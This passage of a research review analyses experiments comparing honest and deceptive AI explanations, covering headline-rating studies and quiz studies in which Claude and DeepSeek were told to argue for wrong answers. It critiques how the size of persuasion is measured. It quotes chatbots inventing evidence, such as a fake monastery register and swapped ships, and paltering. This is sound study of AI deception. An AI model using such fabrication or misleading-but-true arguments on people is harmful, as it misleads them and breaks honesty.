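Absolute change also counts movement away from the AI's position, but the final ratings suggest there was little of it. On true headlines, final ratings averaged 3.77 after honest explanations and 2.36 after deceptive ones, a difference of 1.41 points. Random assignment should have given both sets of ratings about the same starting average, so the net movements toward the AI's verdict should add up to about 1.41. The absolute changes, 0.54 for honest explanations and 0.94 for deceptive ones, add up to 1.48, only slightly more. If the starting averages were equal, deceptive explanations would still lead by at least 0.33 points when scored by net movement toward the AI's verdict. For false headlines, the net movements add up to about 1.03 and the absolute changes to 1.07, so the lead would be at least 0.25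 points.

One figure in the appendix doesn't fit well with this. Danry and colleagues report that people were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive explanations than before any feedback. If nearly all the movement in ratings was toward the AI's verdict, the drop should have been about 20 points. The raw ratings are public, so a reanalysis that checks which way each rating moved could resolve the discrepancy.

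If the calculation is right, people's average ratings started at about 3.25 on true headlines and about 2 on false ones. Assuming that people who saw only verdicts started from the same averages, a false verdict without an explanation moved them by about 0.64 points on true headlines, and a correct one by about 0.37. Well over half of the lead of deceptive explanations on true headlines was therefore present without any explanation. On false headlines, verdicts alone moved people by 0.39 points when they were wrong and 0.32 when they were right, so most of the lead appeared only with explanations. Part of the lead may reflect where people started, since false verdicts had more room to move their ratings.

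### Why trivia came out differently

On trivia, people readily followed the AI even when it gave no reasons. They rated false statements at 3.48 after the AI called them true, and true statements at 2.43 after the AI called them false, so the AI's verdict alone was enough to make people rate false statements higher than true ones. Adding a deceptive explanation did not significantly change either rating.

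Danry and colleagues discuss this contrast at some length in the preprint, but the 2025 paper drops the discussion and keeps the trivia results in its appendix tables. They suggest that people care less about trivia than about news, so they accept an answer without needing reasons. Participants also rated themselves less knowledgeable about false trivia than about false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 on a five-point scale), with no such difference for true statements. The researchers didn't test whether either factor explains the result.

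The trivia explanations may also have been easier to recognize as false. In separate explanations, the AI claimed that every consonant in Scrabble except B is worth four points, that the moon is more than two million kilometers wide, and that Meryl Streep had been nominated for only one Academy Award and had never won. A reader might well have trusted the AI more if it had given only its verdict.

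The results don't clearly show that explanations affected headlines and trivia differently. Explanations had a significant effect in one case and not in the other, but that alone doesn't show that the two effects differ. On true statements the effects were fairly close, at 0.25 points for headlines and 0.18 for trivia. Different people judged the two kinds of statement, so the interaction terms can be compared more formally. They differ by 0.31 for false statements (standard error about 0.19) and by 0.44 for true statements (standard error about 0.29). Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for significance.

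The paper also doesn't compare deceptive with honest explanations for trivia, since the column that seems to do so is about headlines. The evidence for the claim in the title therefore comes only from 28 news headlines, most of them about American politics.

### Who was persuaded, and by which explanations

Danry and colleagues also examined whether some people were more easily influenced than others and whether some explanations were more persuasive. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer, made no significant difference to how people responded to deceptive feedback. People who said they trusted the AI more were more influenced by its false verdicts, but explanations did not increase this effect. Since the researchers asked about trust after the task, that trust may have been partly a result of agreeing with the AI. People who considered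 themselves knowledgeable were more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, and logically invalid explanations of these headlines were less persuasive. To explain why deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, the researchers cite evidence that false news spreads because it is novel and emotional, and suggest that deceptive explanations may have the same advantage. However, they didn't measure novelty, and they had found no significant difference in sentiment between honest and deceptive explanations.

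The finding about knowledge also rests on a misread interaction term. The reported coefficient of +0.18 has to be added to the other terms that involve knowledge. With those included, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.05 points lower than people with average self-rated knowledge did after deceptive explanations, and 0.16 points lower after false verdicts without explanations. So people who thought they knew the topic lost most of a small advantage when the AI gave reasons, but they did not become more gullible than average.

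The finding about logic is more plausible but rests on very few examples. Of the 11 deceptive explanations for false headlines, four were valid and seven were invalid. By the paper's coefficients, people rated these headlines at 2.58 after valid explanations and 2.35 after invalid ones. But the valid and invalid explanations were also for different headlines. One of the valid explanations supported the claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. One of the invalid explanations, for the claim that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay, described a photo of a dead man in his underwear who was also wearing a shirt and black pants. People may have doubted the Cheney story because the argument was bad or because the story itself was much less likely.

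Danry and colleagues say in their discussion that they did not find any effect of invalid deceptive explanations on beliefs about false headlines. Their table appears to contradict this, since people rated false headlines 2.35 on average after these explanations, well above the roughly 1.7 they gave after honest feedback. For true headlines, the validity of the deceptive explanations made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). These averages may include some ratings of headlines shown with a verdict but no explanation, because the table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, although the researchers say they analyzed only those with explanations.

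In another analysis, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 split each deceptive explanation into separate claims and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think each claim supported the AI's verdict. On false headlines, people moved further toward the verdict when this score was higher. The preprint reports the same for true headlines, but its coefficient of −1.36 is again an interaction term, and adding it to the 1.26 for false headlines leaves −0.10, or almost no effect. How believable the claims were in themselves had no significant effect. This suggests that a deceptive explanation for a false headline needs to seem relevant to be persuasive. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and, as with the analysis of logical validity, explanations that seemed relevant may have been attached to headlines that were easier to believe.

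## Quiz experiments with chatbots arguing for right and wrong answers

Participants in the headline experiment could not reply to the AI. In May 2025, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues posted *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, which reported an experiment with live conversations, newer models and cash prizes. The researchers have since revised the paper, changing its title and listing Liu first. The revised version reports two studies, one with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one with DeepSeek v3.

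### How the quiz worked

In the first study, 1,242 Americans took part through Prolific on February 10, 2025. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude.

Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, and the persuader argued for the answer set by the random tags described earlier. The quiz taker and persuader chatted for two to three minutes and had to write at least two messages each. The quiz taker then chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

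Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive persuaders earned another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers. These bonuses gave the quiz takers a reason to resist bad advice and the human persuaders a reason to try hard. Claude's instructions included the right answer and the answer it should argue for, and explicitly allowed it to lie. They also called for brief messages with an occasional typo, as if written in a hurry.

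Because the tags were random, honest and deceptive arguments went to the same people and, unlike in the LSAT task of Bansal and colleagues, covered the same questions. But nobody in the quiz study was given a recommended answer with no explanation, so the results can't isolate the effect of the persuader's reasons. Some human persuaders gave hardly any reasons, including one who recommended New Zealand as the country southeast of Australia because it "sounds better".

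### Trivia, illusions and forecasts

The questions came from three sets of 18. The trivia set consisted of true-or-false statements, many with a catch. One false statement was that Ederle is the last name of the first man to swim the English Channel. Gertrude Ederle was the first woman to do so. Another false statement was that Luther is the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany.

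In the illusion set, the researchers had usually made up the wrong answer. Quiz takers had to say, for example, whether Daniel Risch was prime minister of Liechtenstein or of "Bozenschloss". Liu and colleagues describe the wrong options as nonexistent, but a few are real, such as insects, offered as the food of vampire bats. The invented options gave honest persuaders an easy argument, while deceptive persuaders had to defend something that didn't exist. When Claude argued that Edvard Munch was famous for *The Scream*, it pointed out that the alternative, "The Ballet of the Swan", was not a real painting.

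The forecasting questions asked about events two weeks away, such as whether Tesla's stock price would rise or whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House, so quiz takers couldn't look up the answers.

The published chats show how a persuader can add evidence when asked. Claude told one quiz taker that Luther was the reformer's first name and that historical documents called him "Luther Martin". When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude cited the register of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, which supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther", and early letters signed with that name alone. On another question, Claude had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. It swapped his ship with Captain Cook's, claiming that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* and Cook on the *Beagle*. A human persuader with the same task said that Darwin's ship was the *Terrier*, named after the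 boat builder's favorite breed of dog.

### Results with Claude

The table gives the main results of the first study, in percent. The last column compares accuracy with that of the solo control.

| Persuader | Argued for | Compliance | Accuracy | Difference from solo control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solo control) | – | – | 70.2 | – |
| Claude | right answer | 88.6 | 82.4 | +12.2 |
| Claude | wrong answer | 45.7 | 55.1 | −15.1 |
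| Human | right answer | 85.1 | 78.0 | +7.8 |
| Human | wrong answer | 35.4 | 62.4 | −7.8 |

Claude was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. It also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident wording partly explains Claude's lead. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the humans did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used such words.

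Of the quiz takers who chatted with Claude, 91 percent correctly guessed that it was an AI. Those who chatted with a human were split almost evenly on whether they had talked to a human or an AI, and the ones who believed it was an AI were no more or less compliant than the others. This fits the MIT group's first headline experiment, where labeling an explanation as human or AI made no significant difference.

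Chatting also made people more confident. Those who talked to Claude rated their confidence at 78.9 on average, compared with 66.5 for those in the control group, who worked alone. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the people who talked to it were about 69 percent accurate overall, no better than the control group.

### What the study set out to test

Liu and colleagues preregistered five research questions. Three were whether the LLM is more persuasive than humans overall, when arguing for right answers, and when arguing for wrong ones. The other two were whether honest persuaders raise accuracy and whether deceptive ones lower it. They did not preregister a question about whether deception persuades more than honesty, so the study provides only indirect evidence on this.

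Claude achieved higher compliance than the human persuaders, by 10.3 points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones. The larger lead for wrong answers doesn't mean Claude's deceptive arguments were more persuasive than its honest ones, because the human persuaders may have been worse at defending wrong answers.

One preregistered check compared honest and deceptive arguments directly. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.6 times as high when Claude argued for the right answer as when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, they were about 2.5 times as high. These ratios don't show whether honest arguments helped more than deceptive ones hurt, because that depends on how people would have answered without a persuader.

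### How the researchers scored forecasts

When Claude argued for right answers, compliance was 88.6 percent and accuracy was 82.4 percent. Most of this gap comes from the forecasts, since on trivia and illusions, choosing the right answer Claude argued for was the same as being correct.

No right answer existed on the day of the quiz, so the researchers used the trend of the previous two weeks instead. If New York had become warmer, "honest" persuasion meant arguing that it would be warmer still in another two weeks, and "deceptive" persuasion meant arguing the opposite. The researchers scored compliance by the trend but accuracy by what happened. The trend held for 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, the "deceptive" persuader had argued for the answer that turned out to be right, and quiz takers who followed an "honest" persuader were scored as compliant but wrong.

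A further complication is that the researchers told Claude to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, and that outcome may not have matched the trend. They therefore had Claude classify each attempt afterwards as honest or deceptive, which changed compliance with deceptive arguments by only about 0.2 points. Still, arguing against a two-week trend is not deception in the usual sense, because nobody knows yet whether the conclusion is false.

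Forecasts probably account for about four points of the six-point gap between compliance and accuracy. People complied with honest persuasion on about 78 percent of forecasts, but they would have been right on only about 65 percent if they followed the trend equally often whether or not it later held. Forecasts made up a third of the quiz, so this difference lowers average accuracy by about four points.

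Something else also seems to have lowered the accuracy scores. On trivia and illusions alone, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 28.2 percent of the time when a human persuader argued for it, so their accuracy should have been 71.8 percent, but the paper reports 68.5 percent. With honest human persuaders, compliance and accuracy should be equal, but compliance was 89.8 percent and the reported differences imply an accuracy of only about 85 percent. Perhaps unanswered questions counted as wrong for accuracy but not for compliance, although the methods section describes both scores as averages over answered questions.

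### The second study, with DeepSeek

In the second study, 374 Americans took the quiz with DeepSeek v3 and 185 took it alone. The researchers kept the trivia and illusion questions and replaced the forecasts with 12 questions about conspiracy theories and six about finance.

Half of the conspiracy claims were true, such as the claims that the CIA secretly tested LSD on citizens and that tobacco companies hid evidence that smoking is harmful. The other half were false, such as the claim that a Hollywood studio staged the moon landings. The finance questions included the false claim that gold had risen in value more than the S&P 500 stock index over the past century.

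People who answered alone got 75.3 percent of the questions right. People who chatted with DeepSeek got 83.6 percent right when it argued for the right answer (+8.3 points) and 57.8 percent when it argued for a wrong one (−17.5 points). Across both kinds of chat, they were about five points less accurate than people who answered alone, but their average confidence was about ten points higher.

Some of DeepSeek's deceptive arguments contained no false facts. To defend the statement about Luther's first name, it told a quiz taker that Martin Luther had posted his 95 theses in Wittenberg and that everyone learns about this in school. This is another case of paltering, because the story has no bearing on which of his names came first.

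The second study had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, on trivia and illusion questions only. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, but not when arguing for right ones or overall. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

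### Results by kind of question

Compliance was higher when chatbots argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the gap was much larger on trivia and illusions than on forecasts. The paper reports compliance for trivia and illusions combined and for all questions combined. The forecast figures are approximations calculated from those two, given that forecasts made up a third of the first quiz. For forecasts, "right" means in line with the trend. All figures are percentages.

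| Persuader | Trivia and illusions, right answer | Trivia and illusions, wrong answer | Forecasts, "right" answer | Forecasts, "wrong" answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 94.0 | 40.0 | about 78 | about 57 |
| Human | 89.8 | 28.2 | about 76 | about 50 |
| DeepSeek | 91.9 | 34.7 | – | – |

With Claude, compliance was 54 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones on trivia and illusions, but only about 21 points higher on forecasts. Liu and colleagues had expected that people might be easier to persuade when they have to guess than when they may already know the answer. Compliance with wrong answers was indeed higher on forecasts, but compliance with right answers was lower, probably because fewer people would have chosen those answers anyway.

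The pattern was different for accuracy. Excluding forecasts, Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by about 19. The averages for the full quiz were +12.2 and −15.1, which implies effects of about +9 and −7 on forecasts. Deception therefore had the larger effect on questions with known answers. Honesty had a slightly larger effect on forecasts, but the difference is too small to mean much. The four forecasts on which the trend failed also pull both forecast effects toward zero.

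Liu and colleagues show the results for the new finance and conspiracy questions only as bars in a chart, but the averages allow a rough estimate. When DeepSeek argued for right answers, people chose them 91.9 percent of the time on trivia and illusions but only 83.6 percent of the time over the whole quiz, which implies about 67 percent on finance and conspiracies. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, the same calculation gives about 43 percent right on those questions. Both estimates may be several points too low if the unexplained shortfall in accuracy scores also affected this study. Even so, they suggest that when DeepSeek argued honestly, people were wrong far more often on finance and conspiracies than on trivia and illusions.

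### Two opposite readings

Quiz takers complied much more often with arguments for right answers than for wrong ones. They chose the answer Claude was assigned to argue for 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent when it was wrong, and the gap was even wider with human persuaders. These figures are averages over ten questions, and people became more resistant to the chatbots' wrong answers as the quiz went on.

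For both chatbots, deceptive arguments changed people's accuracy more than honest ones did. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while its honest ones raised it by 12.2. DeepSeek's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, more than twice the 8.3-point gain from its honest ones. For human persuaders, the gain and the loss were exactly equal.

The paper doesn't test whether the losses were larger than the gains, but its standard deviations and group sizes allow an approximate test. For Claude, the difference is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. For DeepSeek, the difference is 9.2 points with a standard error between 3 and 4, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

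The problem with the accuracy scores could still explain much of this difference. If the scores of all the people who chatted were too low, honest arguments would look less helpful than they were and deceptive ones more harmful. The human persuaders' scores on trivia and illusions were too low by three to four points in each direction. An error of that size in the chatbot groups would explain all of Claude's difference and most of DeepSeek's.

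Unlike compliance, changes in accuracy exclude the right answers that people would have given without a persuader. But in the first study, people in the solo control group already answered 70.2 percent of questions correctly, so an honest persuader could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by up to 70.2.

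## How starting beliefs distort the comparison

The quiz takers' high starting accuracy left a deceptive persuader much more room to move them than it left an honest one. This room to move is the distance between a person's starting belief and the end of the scale toward which the persuader pushes. Most experiments of this kind have the same imbalance, because people are right more often than chance on most of the questions that researchers choose. An honest explanation therefore usually supports what people already believe, while a deceptive one usually contradicts it.

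Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their quiz and say it could partly explain why deception had the larger effects. Danry and colleagues mention a ceiling effect, in which people are already so close to the top of a scale that further improvement can't show, as a possible reason why scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no difference. They don't apply the idea to their comparison of deceptive and honest explanations.

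### Equal force, unequal change

Suppose someone rates a true statement at 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An honest explanation can raise the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. If the two explanations are equally forceful, in that each moves the rating a quarter of the way to its end of the scale, the honest one changes the rating by +0.25 and the deceptive one by −0.75. Comparing the sizes of these changes makes deception look three times as persuasive.

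More generally, if the starting rating is *s* and each explanation covers a share *k* of its room, the honest explanation of a true statement moves the rating by *k*(5 − *s*) and the deceptive one by *k*(*s* − 1). The ratio of the deceptive change to the honest one is

(*s* − 1) / (5 − *s*)

The share *k* cancels out, so the ratio depends only on people's average starting rating, *s*. The ratio is 1 at the midpoint of the scale, about 1.7 at a rating of 3.5, and 3 at a rating of 4. If people start out mostly wrong, with an average rating of 2, the ratio is one third, so honest explanations look three times as persuasive. For false statements, the ratio is inverted to (5 − *s*) / (*s* − 1).

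### The headline experiment

In the larger headline experiment, deceptive explanations moved people 1.74 times as far as honest ones, for both true and false headlines. Setting the formulas equal to 1.74 gives an average starting belief of about 3.54 for true headlines and 2.46 for false ones. If people had started there, the difference in room to move would explain the whole effect.

As calculated earlier, people's average starting belief was about 3.25 for true headlines and about 2 for false ones. If random assignment made these averages equal for honest and deceptive explanations, both estimates are off by at most 0.05 points.

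| | Starting average | Honest: change / room | Share covered | Deceptive: change / room | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.25 | 0.54 / 1.75 | 31% | 0.94 / 2.25 | 42% |
| False headlines | 2 | 0.39 / 1 | 39% | 0.68 / 3 | 23% |

On true headlines, people started closer to the middle than 3.54, so room to move explains only part of deceptive explanations' lead. If deceptive explanations had covered the same share of the available room as honest ones did, they would have moved people by 0.69 points instead of 0.94. That would leave 0.25 points of the 0.40-point lead. Applying the deceptive share to both instead would leave 0.19 points. Roughly half of the lead therefore remains after adjusting for room to move.

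For false headlines, correcting for starting beliefs reverses the result. Deceptive explanations had three times as much room to shift people's beliefs as honest ones did, but shifted them only 1.74 times as far. If they had shifted beliefs by the same proportion of the available room as honest explanations did, the shift would have been about 1.2 points.

The two results almost exactly cancel out. Across all 6,000 ratings, honest and deceptive explanations each moved ratings about 33 percent as far as they could have. By this measure, the experiment shows no overall advantage for deception.

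The remaining differences also follow a pattern that may have little to do with honesty. Among explanations that a headline was false, deceptive ones covered 42 percent of their room and honest ones covered 39 percent. Among explanations that a headline was true, deceptive ones covered 23 percent and honest ones covered 31 percent. People in this experiment seem to have been easier to talk out of a headline than into one, which helps deceptive explanations of true headlines because they argue that the headline is false.

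The first experiment, which used 14 headlines, showed the opposite pattern. Explanations arguing that a headline was true moved people 66 percent of the way from their starting belief to full belief when honest, and 59 percent when deceptive. Those arguing that a headline was false moved people 45 percent of the way to full disbelief when honest, and 21 percent when deceptive. Danry and colleagues had found that honest and deceptive explanations shifted beliefs by about the same number of points, but people started out about 58 percent accurate on average, so honest explanations had less room to move them. If true and false headlines count equally, honest explanations achieved 56 percent of the possible shift and deceptive ones 42 percent.

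These calculations use averages, which is enough if everyone moves by the same share of the room they have left on the scale, but not if people near the ends move by a smaller share. Analyzing the individual ratings that Danry and colleagues released could show whether they do.

### The quizzes

Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points out of a possible 29.8 (41 percent), while its deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points out of a possible 70.2 (22 percent). DeepSeek's honest arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, or 34 percent of the possible gain, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 17.5 points, or 23 percent of the possible loss. For both chatbots, deceptive arguments changed accuracy by more points, but honest arguments achieved a larger share of the possible change. By a rough calculation from the reported standard deviations, the difference between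 shares is 19 points for Claude, about three standard errors, and ten points for DeepSeek, less than one and a half standard errors. Only Claude's difference is clearly more than chance.

The ceiling also appears in individual scores. Of the people who chatted with Claude, 34 percent correctly answered every question on which it argued for the right answer, so a better argument could not have raised their scores on those questions.

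Chatbots also had less room to outperform humans when arguing for right answers, because human persuaders already achieved 85.1 percent compliance there. Claude's lead over them closed 23 percent of the remaining gap to full compliance for right answers and 16 percent for wrong ones. In raw points, the lead was only 3.5 for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones, which makes Claude look especially good at deceiving. The same could apply to DeepSeek, which beat the humans significantly only when it argued for wrong answers.

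### Why the choice of scale matters

Dividing by the available room also assumes something about persuasion: that moving people from 70 to 85 percent accuracy takes as much persuasive force as moving them from 70 to 35 percent, because both are half of the available distance. A common alternative is to measure changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an event. A probability of 75 percent, for example, means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. An increase of one unit in log-odds takes someone from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent.

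Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, is the reason for using this unit. Under the rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting belief, so it adds the same amount to the log-odds. Two arguments that provide equally strong evidence for opposite sides therefore shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

In the toy example, a rating of 4 corresponds to 75 percent. Moving up one unit of log-odds raises the rating by 0.56, and moving down one unit lowers it by 0.90. Deception therefore looks 1.6 times as persuasive as honesty in raw points, not three times. The log-odds scale also corrects for the starting point, but by less.

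The table compares the three measures for the quizzes. The human persuaders are from the first study.

| Persuader | Points: honest / deceptive | Share of room | Log-odds | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +12.2 / −15.1 | 41% / 22% | +0.69 / −0.65 | deceptive in points, honest in share, about equal in log-odds |
| DeepSeek | +8.3 / −17.5 | 34% / 23% | +0.51 / −0.80 | deceptive in points, honest in share, deceptive in log-odds |
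| Human | +7.8 / −7.8 | 26% / 11% | +0.41 / −0.35 | equal in points, honest in share, about equal in log-odds |

Measured in log-odds, DeepSeek's deceptive explanations had a larger effect than its honest ones, but the gap of 0.29 is uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.18. The gap also depends on the accuracy scores, which may be a few points too low for everyone who chatted. Adding three points to both of DeepSeek's scores makes the changes +0.75 for honest explanations and −0.68 for deceptive ones, so honesty has the slightly larger effect.

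The results for headlines can also be converted to log-odds by treating a rating of 1 as 0 percent and a rating of 5 as 100 percent. On true headlines, honest explanations moved the average by 0.56 units and deceptive ones by 0.91. On false headlines, honest explanations moved it by about 0.62 and deceptive ones by about 0.73. Deceptive explanations had the larger effect on true headlines on every scale. On false headlines, their effect was much larger in points and slightly larger in log-odds, but smaller as a share of the room ratings had to move.

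The right scale depends on how people arrive at their answers, which a group average can't show. Suppose quiz takers either know the answer or guess between the two options. If 70.2 percent of answers are right, then about 40 percent of all answers come from people who know and 60 percent from people who guess, half of them correctly. An honest persuader can help only the 30 percent who would have guessed wrong, while a deceptive one can mislead the 30 percent who would have guessed right and perhaps also the 40 percent who know.

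If people who know the answer can't be talked out of it, deceptive and honest arguments have the same room to change answers, and comparing raw points is fair. Claude's deceptive arguments would then have covered 51 percent of that room and its honest ones 41 percent. If people who know the answer are as easy to persuade as people who guessed, it is correct to divide the deceptive arguments' effect by the full 70.2 points, and the honest arguments are more persuasive. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, since someone who is sure of an answer can still be persuaded to change it, but less easily than someone who guessed.

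### Other distortions

Besides counting movement away from the AI as persuasion, absolute belief change also counts noise. If people re-rated every headline half a point higher or lower at random, the average absolute change would be 0.5, almost as much as the 0.54 that followed honest explanations of true headlines. The final ratings in the larger headline experiment rule out much of this noise, because nearly all of the movement was toward the AI's verdict. If an experiment reported only absolute changes, readers couldn't tell how much of the change was noise.

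The preset slider that Danry and colleagues used for the second rating probably reduced such noise. But it may also have hidden small changes, which honest explanations tend to produce. If people moved the slider only when their belief had shifted by at least half a point, the data in the toy example would include the deceptive explanation's 0.75-point change but not the honest explanation's 0.25-point change. Nobody has tested whether this happened, but researchers could do so by giving some participants a blank slider for the second rating.

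Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A person's first rating is partly accidental, because they may misread a headline or click too far to the right. Some people who gave a true headline the top rating did so by accident, and they would rate it lower the second time even without an explanation. That drop would make a deceptive explanation look more persuasive than it was, and an honest one less persuasive.

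Accidental highs and lows in the first rating largely cancel out when researchers average over everyone, but they become a serious problem when researchers select cases by that rating. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the questions selected for the last conversation rose from 21 percent before it to 76 percent afterward. Most of this rise is probably due to the conversation, but some of it might have occurred anyway. Researchers could measure how much by having a group answer the same questions twice without a chatbot.

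### Possible remedies

One remedy is to analyze only trials in which the person initially disagreed with the persuader, so that honest persuaders get no credit for answers people had already given. But honest persuaders then face only people who started out wrong, while deceptive persuaders face only people who started out right.

In the example with knowers and guessers, everyone who was wrong was guessing, while well over half of those who were right knew the answer. Suppose that any persuader, honest or deceptive, persuades 60 percent of guessers and 20 percent of knowers. The honest persuader then succeeds in 60 percent of disagreement trials and the deceptive one in only about 37 percent. This analysis can therefore produce a truth advantage between equally forceful persuaders, just as the raw comparison can produce a deception advantage.

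Researchers can reduce this problem by matching starting confidence, for example by comparing people who were 80 percent sure of a right answer with people who were 80 percent sure of a wrong one. This should separate most people who know the answer from most who are guessing. But people can give the same confidence rating for different reasons. One person may be 80 percent sure because they remember reading the answer, and another because it sounds familiar. The first can check the persuader's argument against that memory. On easy questions, a confident wrong answer is also more likely to be a slip, which the person would correct on a second look regardless of who was arguing. Both effects would make the honest persuader look more effective.

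Liu and colleagues suggest choosing questions that about half of people get right on their own. Honest and deceptive explanations then have equal room to change people's answers, and the same effect is larger whether it is measured in points, shares or log-odds. But on a question with two options, people who know nothing also score about 50 percent. A quiz made up of such questions would be mostly about obscure facts, or about facts that half of people know and the other half have wrong. People would also lack much of the knowledge that might help them recognize a false argument, so the quiz would tend to show the two kinds of explanation to be equally persuasive. Liu and colleagues didn't use this approach, partly because they wanted questions on which people have some knowledge or intuition, as they usually do outside the laboratory.

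Balancing starting beliefs doesn't remove every other difference either. In the first headline experiment, people's starting accuracy on true headlines was very close to 50%, and honest explanations had by far the larger effect there. This isn't a clean measurement of the truth advantage, because deceptive explanations had the larger effect on false headlines, by more than the difference in how far beliefs could move can explain. A fair test needs statements balanced for starting belief, with equal numbers of true and false ones.

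The most radical remedy is to invent the facts. Researchers could make up an island and its history, decide by coin toss which of two statements about it is true, and have a chatbot argue for one or the other. Nobody would have a starting belief, so neither side would have more room to change people's minds. But nobody would have any relevant knowledge either, so a false statement about the island would fit with what people already know just as well as a true one. If the chatbot weren't told which statement was true, the honest and deceptive arguments would be interchangeable and would be guaranteed to persuade equally. If it were told, the experiment could test whether a model argues differently when it is lying, which is a useful but much narrower question than whether people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths about the real world.

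The illusion questions in the quiz don't serve this purpose, because the researchers had invented only wrong answers.

### Whether the correction matters in practice

One could object that this rescaling obscures a real danger. If most people start out right, a deceptive AI can do more harm than an honest one can do good, and someone persuaded of something false is no better off because their belief had more room to change. Deceptive explanations lowered the average rating of true headlines from 3.25, on the believing side of the scale's midpoint, to 2.36, on the disbelieving side.

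The raw figures are the right ones for deciding whether to use an AI adviser. For example, with gains of 12.2 points and losses of 15.1, Claude would have had to argue for the right answer on about 55 percent of the questions for quiz takers to do as well as people working alone. DeepSeek would have had to do so on about 68 percent. These estimates assume that people would respond to each argument in the same way if the mix of right and wrong answers changed, which is doubtful because they became more resistant to wrong answers as the quiz went on.

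Raw figures apply only to people with similar starting beliefs. The same two explanations that produced −0.75 and +0.25 for someone who began at 4 would produce −0.25 and +0.75 for someone who began at 2. On a question that most people get wrong, the honest AI would have the larger effect, even though neither AI argued any better or worse. The headline paper's title attributes the difference to the explanations, but raw changes can't support that claim unless both kinds of explanation start with equal room to change beliefs.

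## Truth against falsehood at equal confidence

A fairer comparison requires knowing what each person believed before the persuader began. Liu and colleagues could only compare quiz takers who heard a persuader with a separate group who worked alone, so they couldn't tell which answer a given person would have chosen alone. Jones and colleagues first recorded everyone's answers and confidence, and then had an adviser argue against some of those answers. True and false arguments worked about equally well on people who were unsure, but true arguments worked better on people who were confident, mainly because those who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answers.

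### The questions and the chance baseline

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two options each. Half are about physics, and the rest are about probability, logic and general facts. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is whether the jar is half full on day 5 or day 9 (it is day 9). Another is whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls).

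In the first two experiments, people got 49 percent of the questions right on their own, so true and false arguments had about equal room to persuade them. Liu and colleagues suggested this remedy but didn't use it. Many of the questions have a tempting wrong answer, though they aren't obscure. When people were at least 90 percent confident in an answer, they were wrong 45 percent of the time.

Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or another participant, and had to defend an assigned answer. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct". The first four chats gave the adviser a good, mixed or bad track record. In the last one, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial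 answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Average confidence before the last chat | Adviser's answer in the last chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | 21% | true for about half of people |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | 23% | true for about half of people |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5 or a bare verdict | 95% | always false |
| 4 | 263 adults online | GPT-5 or a human | 90% | true for about half of people |

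The main outcome was compliance, which the researchers compared with the chance rate of switching described earlier, (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence. If Leo answers "day 5" to the sourdough question with 20 percent confidence, his probability of switching by chance is (1 − 0.2)/2, or 40 percent. At 95 percent confidence, it is only 2.5 percent.

This baseline greatly affects comparisons between experiments. In the last chat of the first experiment, compliance was 79 percent and the chance rate was 40 percent. In the third experiment, compliance in chats was only 42 percent, but the chance rate was about 3 percent. In both cases, compliance was about 39 points above chance.

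The formula is an assumption, but it matters little for comparing true with false arguments, because the chance rate is the same for both if people start out equally confident.

Under the formula, zero percent confidence corresponds to a 50 percent probability of being right, the same as a coin toss. Confidence of 50 percent corresponds to a 75 percent probability, and confidence of 90 percent to a 95 percent probability.

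### Rough parity when people were unsure

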